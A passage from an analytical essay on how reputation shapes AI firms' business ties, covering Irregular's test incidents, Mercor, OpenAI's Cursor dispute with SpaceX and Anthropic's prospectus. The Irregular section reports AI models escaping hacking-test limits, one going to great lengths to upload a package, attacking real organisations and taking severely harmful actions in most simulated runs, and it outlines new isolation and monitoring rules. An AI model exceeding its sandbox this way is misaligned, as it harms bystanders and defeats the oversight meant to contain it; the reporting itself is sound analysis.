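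The distinction affects how likely a client should consider another failure. At a conference in November, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure and said the firm had fixed the fault the same day (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). If one engineer chose an unlucky name and forgot one setting, a repeat is fairly unlikely. But Anthropic's incidents run from January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open connection until late July. That suggests Irregular had no reliable way to check whether its tests were isolated, a more serious weakness that takes longer to repair.

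Irregular's public statements made the incidents harder for outsiders to judge. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson would not say whether the fault had affected other clients. If Irregular had told all four developers in late July, it already knew by then that Google was affected. The spokesperson also said that the incidents had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin contrasted this with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which its model had gone to upload the package.

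Later in August, Irregular published its own report, saying it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google did not confirm that it was affected until September, although Irregular's statement suggested that the list of affected developers was already complete. The report described the scenario with the unlucky name but gave little detail on how the internet connection had stayed open for so long. Lahav also published an essay of about 11,000 words in August, apparently *The End-State Fallacy*, on where AI security was heading. Bloomberg noted that the essay left out what had gone wrong in the tests.

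Irregular may have had little choice about when to name Google. A testing firm sees its clients' unreleased models and presumably promises confidentiality, so naming one before the client was ready could have lost Irregular more business than the incidents did. Naming Google earlier could have helped Irregular's reputation with the public but hurt it with the laboratories, which pay for its work.

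### Which laboratories kept Irregular

OpenAI (2026) gave the clearest answer in its post of 4 August, writing that it looked forward to "continuing our partnership together". Irregular had itself paused the tests. OpenAI also planned to review its own rules for outside testing, including when to allow internet access, how to monitor a test and when to stop one.

Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents. In July it had thanked Irregular and said it looked forward to more joint work on security. By 31 August it had resumed outside testing, but only with testers that met new conditions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, tests must run without internet access, and the tester must verify this each time. Before a series of tests, the tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision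 and confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Software must monitor each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic did not name the testers that had resumed, so it is unclear whether Irregular was one of them.

A powerful customer can demand stricter terms like these. Anthropic asked for them from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, so testers that had done nothing wrong must meet them too. Irregular's failure changed the terms for the whole trade, and may not have put Irregular at much of a disadvantage against its competitors.

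Meta said it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. It is unclear whether Meta or Google kept, paused or dropped Irregular.

Irregular's founders have said that business is good. Lahav told the New York Times in August that the firm was still working with AI companies, and in September his co-founder Omer Nevo said that the bad publicity had done no damage. According to *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, in the Israeli business publication Globes, Nevo also said that Irregular was doing more for the big laboratories and had gained Google and OpenAI as clients. But both companies were clients before the disclosures. *Securing the AI Frontier*, a 2025 podcast page from Irregular's investor Sequoia Capital, already describes Lahav as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nevo also spoke of growth "over the past year",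 but most of that year was before July.

Nevo also had a reason to sound confident, because Irregular was raising money. Globes reported a valuation of $1.5bn for the round and thought the earlier reports had created a buzz around the company. The round had not closed, so investors were still only discussing that price. If they pay it, that will be better evidence than Nevo's interview, because they will be risking their own money and can ask to see the contracts.

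### Why a client might treat the two differently

The two failures differ in four ways that could affect a client's decision.

| | Mercor | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Who stood to lose | Clients, whose training secrets may have leaked | Bystanders, whose systems the models entered |
| How easily a client could replace it | Fairly easily, with several large rivals | With more difficulty, since few firms do the same work |
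| Whether clients shared the fault | No sign of it | Yes, at least in Anthropic's case |
| What leaving might reveal | That the client fears for its secrets | That the client's own model and checks also failed |

Mercor competes with Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, while Irregular's clients have fewer alternatives. Irregular helped test Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Anthropic in February 2025, and its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* states that both OpenAI and Anthropic use the firm's tests. A laboratory that has used the same tests for more than a year can compare a new model with its predecessors, and loses part of that comparison if it changes supplier.

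A new tester might not be safer either. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of the institute's own hacking tests. It counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another laboratory. The institute had given the models internet access to make the tests realistic, but had not told them clearly how they could use it. Its staff caught the activity within days, much faster than Irregular or Anthropic.

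Anthropic accepted part of the blame for the Irregular incidents. It had told Claude there was no internet connection without saying which systems were off limits, and it could have checked the connection and read the logs more carefully. Globes reported that Irregular has attributed some of the problem to how its customers had set up their software.

Anthropic's share of the blame then grew. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a flaw in its models, but in September it withdrew that judgement for Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the model's attack with stronger hints that the internet was real, it usually carried on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's own pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.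 Irregular's broken test exposed this fault in the model, and dropping Irregular would not have fixed it.

Publicly firing its tester after such a result would also have been awkward for a laboratory to explain. It could look as if it were blaming the tester for bad news, and journalists would ask why its own staff had not noticed the attacks. Suspending a supplier of training data after a hack raises no such questions and may even look prudent.

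### The decision rule applied to both

Under the decision rule, a client leaves when the cost of staying (p × L + S) exceeds the cost of switching (K + G). The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and all assume a 5% chance of another failure. They also assume that a laboratory would lose $400m if its training secrets leaked and $20m in legal and repair bills if there were another attack on strangers.

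| Decision | p × L | S | K | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Mercor | 20 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Leaves (22 against 10) |
| Another laboratory and Mercor | 20 | 2 | 5 | 25 | Stays (22 against 30) |
| A laboratory and Irregular | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Stays (6 against 15) |

Meta gets a lower G than the other laboratories because it bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. It can move work to Scale and, as a shareholder, benefit from the fees. If OpenAI did the same, it would be sending its training secrets to a company half-owned by a rival. OpenAI could choose Surge or Handshake instead, so the $25m may be too high, but Meta still has an option that its competitors lack.

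In this example, Irregular's clients stay even if the bystanders lose far more than $20m, because the rule includes only the client's losses. A client would leave only if p × L + S rose from $6m to more than $15m, for instance because victims successfully sued the laboratory or a regulator held it responsible for its testers.

### Other explanations for the difference

Meta's stake in Scale could explain why it paused work with Mercor, even if reputation mattered little. If Meta already wanted to shift work to Scale, the breach was a good time to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no such stake and evidently kept Mercor, which fits this explanation. Their decisions also fit a simpler explanation, that Mercor held more sensitive material from Meta than from the others.

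The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of companies, so one test is whether Meta also paused its other affected suppliers. If it did, the breach itself probably drove the decision. If it paused only Mercor while spending more at Scale, its ownership of Scale is the better explanation.

If clients were mainly punishing fault, however, Irregular should have suffered more than Mercor. Irregular's own staff left the internet connection open, while hackers reached Mercor, along with thousands of other victims, through third-party software.

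The timing may have protected Irregular. Cyprus Mail reported that, in the week when OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents, the White House had invited the leading developers to discuss a new voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. That made it a bad time for a developer to lose an outside tester. Mercor's clients faced no comparable pressure to keep buying training data from Mercor in particular.

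The difference may also be smaller than it appears. Meta did not announce its pause with Mercor; people familiar with it told Wired. A laboratory could have paused its work with Irregular without anyone telling a reporter, and OpenAI could have moved some tests elsewhere while continuing the partnership in name. Meta's decision about Irregular would be the most informative, because Meta was a client of both suppliers. If it suspended Mercor and kept Irregular, the same company treated the two failures differently, though its stake in Scale would still have made Mercor easier to give up.

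## SpaceX and xAI, cut off by one rival and hired by another

Mercor and Irregular both had to reassure clients about safety or security. A company can also get a bad reputation for breaking contracts. Partners may then doubt that it will keep its promises, even if they think its systems are unlikely to cause harm. They may worry, for example, that it will deliver late or ignore limits on how it uses a product.

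By the spring of 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a poor record on both. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI that February. In August OpenAI announced it would stop supplying a SpaceX subsidiary because it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Anthropic was already buying computing power from SpaceX, and by October had agreed to spend up to $120.5bn there.

### Grok's failures and the partners who stayed

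In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted the posts, apologised and blamed a software update. Less than a week later the US Department of Defense announced a contract worth up to $200m with xAI, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, so the award shows only that the posts did not lead it to drop xAI.

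Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned set of AI suppliers after the posts. But in September 2025 it agreed to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency.

Around January 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted how Grok could edit pictures of real people. Investors and the American military continued to do business with xAI. The company announced in early January that it had raised $20bn from investors including Nvidia, and later that month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the Pentagon would add Grok to the AI tools on its networks.

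The people in the images were third parties, so the harm to them barely changed the Pentagon's own risk from using Grok. The image editor poses little risk to an official who uses Grok to summarise documents. The antisemitic posts were more relevant to a buyer, because they showed that one update could drastically change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. The Pentagon may have thought it could manage that risk by testing Grok before use, or it may have wanted several suppliers. As with Cruise, government regulators imposed the restrictions. Government customers mostly kept working with xAI.

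### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Programmers use Cursor to write software with AI models from several developers. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60bn to gain a product that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and that Cursor would receive no new models in the meantime.

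OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would use its technology within its terms, and cited two earlier breaches. Twitter, now X and part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. That violation was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy some of its ability cheaply. OpenAI based its decision on Cursor's new owner and did not accuse Cursor itself of any wrongdoing.

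The post did not mention Grok's antisemitic remarks or the sexualised images. OpenAI may have left them out because a breach is a simpler reason to end a contract. Criticising another company's safety record would also have been awkward, because OpenAI had published its reports on the Hugging Face attack two days earlier.

Safety still entered the decision indirectly. OpenAI wrote that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A developer controls such a model partly through technical safeguards and partly through contract terms, so it loses one way of preventing harm if a large customer ignores the terms. A reputation for breaking agreements can therefore make a customer look unsafe even if its own products have never hurt anyone.

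Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Hits Back At OpenAI Over Decision To End Cursor Deal* (2026). Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, and that the two sides were talking. The 5% is Cursor's own figure, and Truell had reason to make the loss sound small. It also excludes Astra, a model OpenAI began releasing a few days later.

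The shutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. It had apparently gone without direct access to Astra for about three months, so the refusal to supply new models was the only part of the August decision with much practical effect.

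OpenAI said the new agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but the details of those protections are unclear. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### Distrust, rivalry or bargaining

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, on the August decision: "It boils down to trust". But OpenAI had other reasons to want Cursor weakened. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150bn, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and a jury had rejected the case in May because he filed it too late. SpaceX was also a direct competitor. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC treated the withdrawal as a competitive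 move that would strengthen Codex.

Rivalry over coding tools can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had kept supplying Cursor while Codex competed with it. But the new owner made the competition more serious, since SpaceX had its own models and, according to Fortune, was training another one jointly with Cursor. If SpaceX used OpenAI's answers in that training, it would break its agreement and become a stronger competitor. The rivalry would therefore give OpenAI more reason to worry about whether it could trust SpaceX, since a breach by a company that built no models would harm OpenAI less.

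The planned cutoff would have given OpenAI only partial protection against copying. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys, and some of that traffic would presumably still have passed through Cursor's software. But OpenAI would have kept a direct relationship with each of those developers and no longer depended on a single contract with SpaceX. The arrangement is consistent with OpenAI wanting to keep the developers as customers but remove the intermediary, and it could have wanted that for either reason.

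The notice may also have been a bargaining move. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed hands. If OpenAI had let that period pass while it negotiated, it would have lost its strongest threat. Instead, it gave notice at once and chose the latest possible shutoff date, which left 76 days for talks. A company that only wanted better terms would have done the same, so the August notice is weaker evidence that OpenAI had decided to leave than the headlines suggested.

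In December SpaceX still had the same owner and the same history of broken agreements as in August. If OpenAI gave its real reason, the new protections must have lowered the risk enough to make up for that history. OpenAI credited both the new terms and technical progress by the two teams, which could have included a way to detect or block misuse. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays other, unconfirmed explanations from TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

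The contract's terms would help distinguish between these explanations. A right to inspect SpaceX's training data, or penalties for distillation, would suggest that OpenAI was worried about another breach. If the main changes were a higher price or a purchase of computing power, the talk of trust was probably largely a negotiating position.

### Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX

Anthropic was short of computing power. Its customers had been running into limits on how much they could use Claude, and some were moving their work to Codex, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). SpaceX owned data centres built for xAI, and Musk had said that his company didn't need all of their capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026). On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would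 take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX grew quickly. In May, the price was $1.25bn a month until May 2029, or nearly $45bn in all, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). By 26 October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the two companies had signed and amended several agreements, and the maximum price had reached $120.5bn. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which was due in December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Three months at that rate would cost $9.3bn, well above the $5.6bn that Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026.

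The $120.5bn is a maximum, because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the last contract would end in late June. At the full $3.1bn a month, it would pay at most about $18.6bn for the first half of 2027, less than a sixth of the $120.5bn.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel without a serious breach, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The terms with SpaceX are looser, which may be because Anthropic was wary of depending on Musk for long or, equally, because SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back for Grok. The deal would end by mid-2027, according to an unconfirmed November account of a meeting with analysts. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take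 the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen, so the looser terms evidently suited him too.

SpaceX also had to overlook Musk's own criticism of Claude. In February he had called it "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of hating several groups of people. By May he had met Anthropic's leaders and said he was impressed. The meeting may have changed his mind, but he also had idle chips and was about to take SpaceX public, so he would have welcomed a large new customer whatever he thought of Claude.

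### What each company needed SpaceX to do

OpenAI relied on SpaceX as a customer, and Anthropic relied on it as a supplier. The table lists the differences between the two relationships.

| | OpenAI's models in Cursor | Anthropic's use of SpaceX's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| How SpaceX could break its word | By training its own models on the answers, or ignoring limits on use | By failing to deliver the capacity, or looking at Anthropic's models and data |
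| How soon its partner would notice | Perhaps never | At once if capacity was missing, perhaps never if SpaceX was spying |
| What SpaceX would lose if caught | Models that served about 5% of Cursor's traffic in August, and later Astra | A customer paying about $3.1bn a month |
| The partner's alternatives | Selling to programmers directly or through other tools | Few suppliers with that much capacity ready |

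Anthropic could do business with SpaceX without believing that SpaceX's managers were especially honest. An unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX would risk that income if it cut the power or copied a model. OpenAI had less protection, because SpaceX might gain a good deal from secretly training on OpenAI's answers and would lose comparatively little if OpenAI found out. A partner's record of keeping agreements matters more when breaking them is profitable and hard to detect.

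Anthropic's largest risk is that, from the spring of 2027, SpaceX can withdraw the capacity with 90 days' notice without breaking any promise. Even a perfect record of keeping agreements would not have removed that risk, because Anthropic had to judge what Musk would want in a year's time, and past contracts are a poor guide to that.

Grok's safety record mattered even less. The chips in Memphis work equally well whatever Grok has posted, and SpaceX's customers for computing power don't have to use Grok. Anthropic did risk looking indifferent to Grok's failures, particularly because it presents itself as careful about safety, and that would raise S in the decision rule. But G, the value Anthropic would give up by going elsewhere, included the customers it was losing for lack of capacity, and the embarrassment would have had to be very damaging to outweigh them.

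The two decisions also give little support to indirect reciprocity, in which a third company would shun SpaceX for what it did to OpenAI. OpenAI was responding to breaches it had suffered itself, which is closer to direct reciprocity. Anthropic was well placed to shun SpaceX but did not. Its first agreement with SpaceX became public about a week after Musk's admission in court, and the two companies were still signing or amending agreements in October, after OpenAI had publicly accused SpaceX of being unreliable. Anthropic had no particular reason to punish anyone on behalf of its main competitor, and it may have discounted an accusation from a company that had been fighting Musk in court.

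## Anthropic's prospectus and what it says reputation is worth

Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 because American law required it to describe its business before selling shares. In it, Anthropic made public the sums it has promised SpaceX. It also described how a loss of trust could hurt the company, knowing that investors could sue if the description was misleading.

### Reading a risk section

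To sell shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that a company can't sell the shares until the statement takes effect and must offer them through a prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, from which investors learned to ask what could go wrong for them.

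Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which went public in June, devoted 38 out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The difference is weak evidence of which company is more dangerous, because lawyers prefer to list every risk. Shareholders who lose money may sue over a serious risk that the company left out, but they have little to complain about if it listed one that never happened. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

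The warnings are more useful as evidence of how damage would spread. Anthropic's managers know which customers can leave easily and what worried buyers ask for. Their statement that customers may demand extra contract terms is therefore some evidence of how customers behave, but not of how many will make such demands. The State of AI, a website about the industry, says that talking about catastrophe used to have few drawbacks for Anthropic and helped set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, however, the company is legally responsible for what it writes.

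OpenAI's prospectus would be the obvious comparison. But OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders can't check whether the company expects the same consequences from a failure.

### How a failure would reach the business

Customers could do the most damage, and quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned in an earlier draft that many large clients had no long-term contract. Most of its revenue also depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, which NDTV Profit describes as a threat to its finances if growth slows. A worried customer can send half of its work to another model on the day it reads the news, without cancelling anything.

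In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m on revenue of $16.96bn. If customers had used Claude 10% less and no costs had fallen, the loss would have been roughly $2.3bn, four times as large. In practice some costs would have fallen too, so the loss would have been smaller than that.

Cloud companies are a second route, because Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own customers. They also have competing models, which Anthropic warns they may favour. Anthropic presents this as a risk from competition, but a serious accident would also give a cloud company a respectable reason to favour its own models.

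One risk for Anthropic is that its staff stop believing in the company. Its founders argue that its mission helps it hire talented people, and they warn that straying from it could undermine the company's culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The warning is plausible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September, had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, The State of AI reports. He still thought the safety work was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead.

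The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that a failure could also force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. Insurance might not cover that expense. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, in which case the loss would fall on the company and the people it had harmed.

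Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This spillover weakens the reward for being careful, because a developer with a perfect record could still be harmed by a competitor's mistake.

### The numbers Anthropic gives

Anthropic discloses how much it depends on particular groups, but apparently doesn't estimate how they would react to a failure. In the table below, the customer figure comes from Newmoney, the cloud figure from 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, and the spending commitments from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

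| Who might react | What Anthropic discloses | What an investor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Five of them provided 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | How many would leave, cut their use or renegotiate |
| Cloud partners | 47% of revenue in 2025 came through Amazon's and Google's platforms | How far their sales of Claude would fall |
| Investors and lenders | $69.8bn of purchases and leases fall due within 12 months | How much more Anthropic would pay to raise money |
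| Staff | About 5,300 employees | How many would resign, and from which teams |
| Government | The orders and restrictions that it has already faced | How likely another one is |

The five customers in the first row paid Anthropic about $8.3bn of its $33.24bn revenue for the nine months, or $1.7bn each on average. Losing one of them over a safety failure would hurt far more than losing hundreds of ordinary business accounts. The New Republic reports that the two largest are probably SpaceX and Microsoft, which together provide about a fifth of revenue. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, so if it fell out with either, it could lose a supplier as well as a customer.

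This information isn't enough to put a price on Anthropic's reputation. An investor would have to multiply each group's importance by its likely reaction, and Anthropic gives numbers only for importance.

### Its own incidents and its safety promises

Anthropic's prospectus mentions the company's recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can happen when AI acts with too much freedom, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These presumably include the attacks on real organisations during outside tests. The prospectus also describes an earlier case of misuse from September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

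Including these events was prudent, since shareholders could object to a warning that described something as only possible when it had already happened. Readers would also want more detail here than anywhere else in the risk section. For example, the number of customers who asked about the incidents before renewing would be better evidence than more discussion of what rogue systems might do.

Anthropic sells itself as a careful company, so it probably has more to lose if customers decide that it isn't. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credited its emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said a misbehaving model could hurt investors in several ways, including lawsuits, slower product releases and lost trust among business customers. Rolfes expected Anthropic to have more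 to say about the problem than almost any other developer because safety is central to its brand.

Anthropic's safety positions can also hurt it among people who fully believe them. The company warns that its public statements about AI risks could be used as evidence against it in court. If it predicts a kind of harm and one of its models then causes that harm, the victims' lawyers can quote the prediction. A company that kept quiet about the risks would look less honest, but lawyers would have fewer statements to use against it.

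### Dario Amodei's reputation

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. Influential politicians, industry figures and regulators have already criticized its executives' positions and statements. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying a Politico report, lists the possible results as investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect employees.

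Amodei's statements about AI risk leave him open to criticism. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. He will look alarmist if nothing like that happens, and people will ask why he was building the technology if it does.

Replacing the chief executive can sometimes repair a company's reputation, but Anthropic's public shareholders would find it hard to force that change. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The board could presumably remove Amodei, but investors who had lost confidence in him could do little except sell their shares.

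### The Pentagon and the export restrictions

Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 were a hard test of its reputation. They were about policy and national security, not safety failures, but they show how differently two audiences can judge the same conduct.

In February Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The defence department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" to national security. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September three appeal judges, who did not all agree, let the designation stand. Anthropic is now seeking a new hearing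 before all of that court's judges.

The Pentagon and Anthropic's admirers largely agreed that the company would refuse some uses of its models even under heavy pressure. The Pentagon therefore saw it as an unreliable supplier, while a customer worried about surveillance might think better of it. Better information about Anthropic would not have reconciled these views, because the disagreement was about what a good supplier does.

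The direct loss was small. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in March that the disputed contract was worth about $200m, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, and the full $200m would equal only 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

The indirect loss could have been much larger. Fortune noted that the damage might spread if people interpreted the designation broadly. A company with defence contracts could have had to drop Claude to protect its own business, whatever it thought of Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's investors were unhappy with Amodei's hard line, while one fund manager dismissed the affair as "just one contract". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Amodei, and two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other shareholders to look for a solution. They used their influence in private, as one would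 expect from partners with large stakes and no easy exit.

The export restrictions affected ordinary customers more directly. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions in late June and the models returned. A customer who had built a product on Fable 5 learned that a dispute between Anthropic and the government could suddenly stop the product from working. That customer could admire Anthropic's principles and still keep a second supplier ready.

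Anthropic warns that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, and that customers may delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contract terms. Some may have done so already. The word "could" does not indicate whether or how often such harm has occurred.

### What customers and cloud partners did

Anthropic's business customers did not leave in large numbers. The number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its existing customers, as a group, spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

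Retention can be this high even if many customers leave. If ten customers each spend $1m, and two then leave over the Pentagon dispute while the other eight increase their spending to $11.25m each, retention is still 900%. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many customers left and why.

Revenue growth slowed from about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. The third quarter began just after the export restrictions and included the disclosure of Anthropic's test incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that either slowed growth. thezvi, a newsletter about AI, points to more ordinary causes. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people claim that summer reduces usage. Any of these could account for a slowdown of that size.

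Amazon's behaviour is easier to interpret. In April, two months after the Pentagon's designation, it finalised an agreement under which Anthropic will spend at least $110bn on Amazon's services over ten years. Amazon also sells to the government, so it had something to lose by staying close to Anthropic, but it evidently thought Anthropic's business was worth more. Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, so it would have lost money if Anthropic had run short of computing power.

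### Boilerplate and omissions

thezvi dismisses most filings of this kind as "repetitious boilerplate" that no one will read, and thinks Anthropic's is mostly no exception. The newsletter also complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Journalists who read the same pages were struck by how alarming they were.

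Both reactions are reasonable, because Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate and to understate. Its lawyers wanted every conceivable harm on the list, while the people selling the shares wanted the company to sound fairly normal. Any software company could warn that bad publicity might hurt sales, so one way to find the useful passages is to look for statements that very few others could have made, such as the disclosure that the government had restricted two of Anthropic's products and that Anthropic had switched both off for every customer.

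Chakravorti objects instead that the prospectus mentions harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover losses to everyone else. His examples come from across the AI industry and include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection program wrongly flagged. He has an interest in the idea, since he created a register of such harms, but he is right about the gap, and the decision rule used earlier has the same gap.

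### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. Demand was strong enough for the company to sell 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, and to price them at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3bn. The shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price, and were up about 18% later in the day, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

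AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, all suppliers to Anthropic, also invested $26bn through a separate private sale, The Tech Portal reported. They did so despite knowing about the warnings, the lawsuits and the test incidents. But they were also helping to finance a customer that will spend much of its money on chips and data centres, so their investment is weaker evidence of trust in Anthropic than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

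The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn, counting shares promised to employees and others. Investors had discussed $2tn in early October. The valuation fell as investors were asking harder questions about debt and returns across the AI industry, so there is no good reason to attribute the $500bn difference to reputational damage.

First-day prices are a poor guide. Most existing shareholders cannot sell freely for up to 180 days, which keeps some potential sellers out of the market. Truist, a financial firm, studied 32 of the largest share offerings and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Analysts' estimates for Anthropic range from a fair value of $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

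On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make new models safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Keeping that promise could mean delaying a model while a competitor releases one. The share price would then reflect whether investors thought Anthropic's reputation for caution was worth the lost sales. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed its test incidents in July, so that disclosure could not affect a share price.

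## How the reputational cost of a failure is measured

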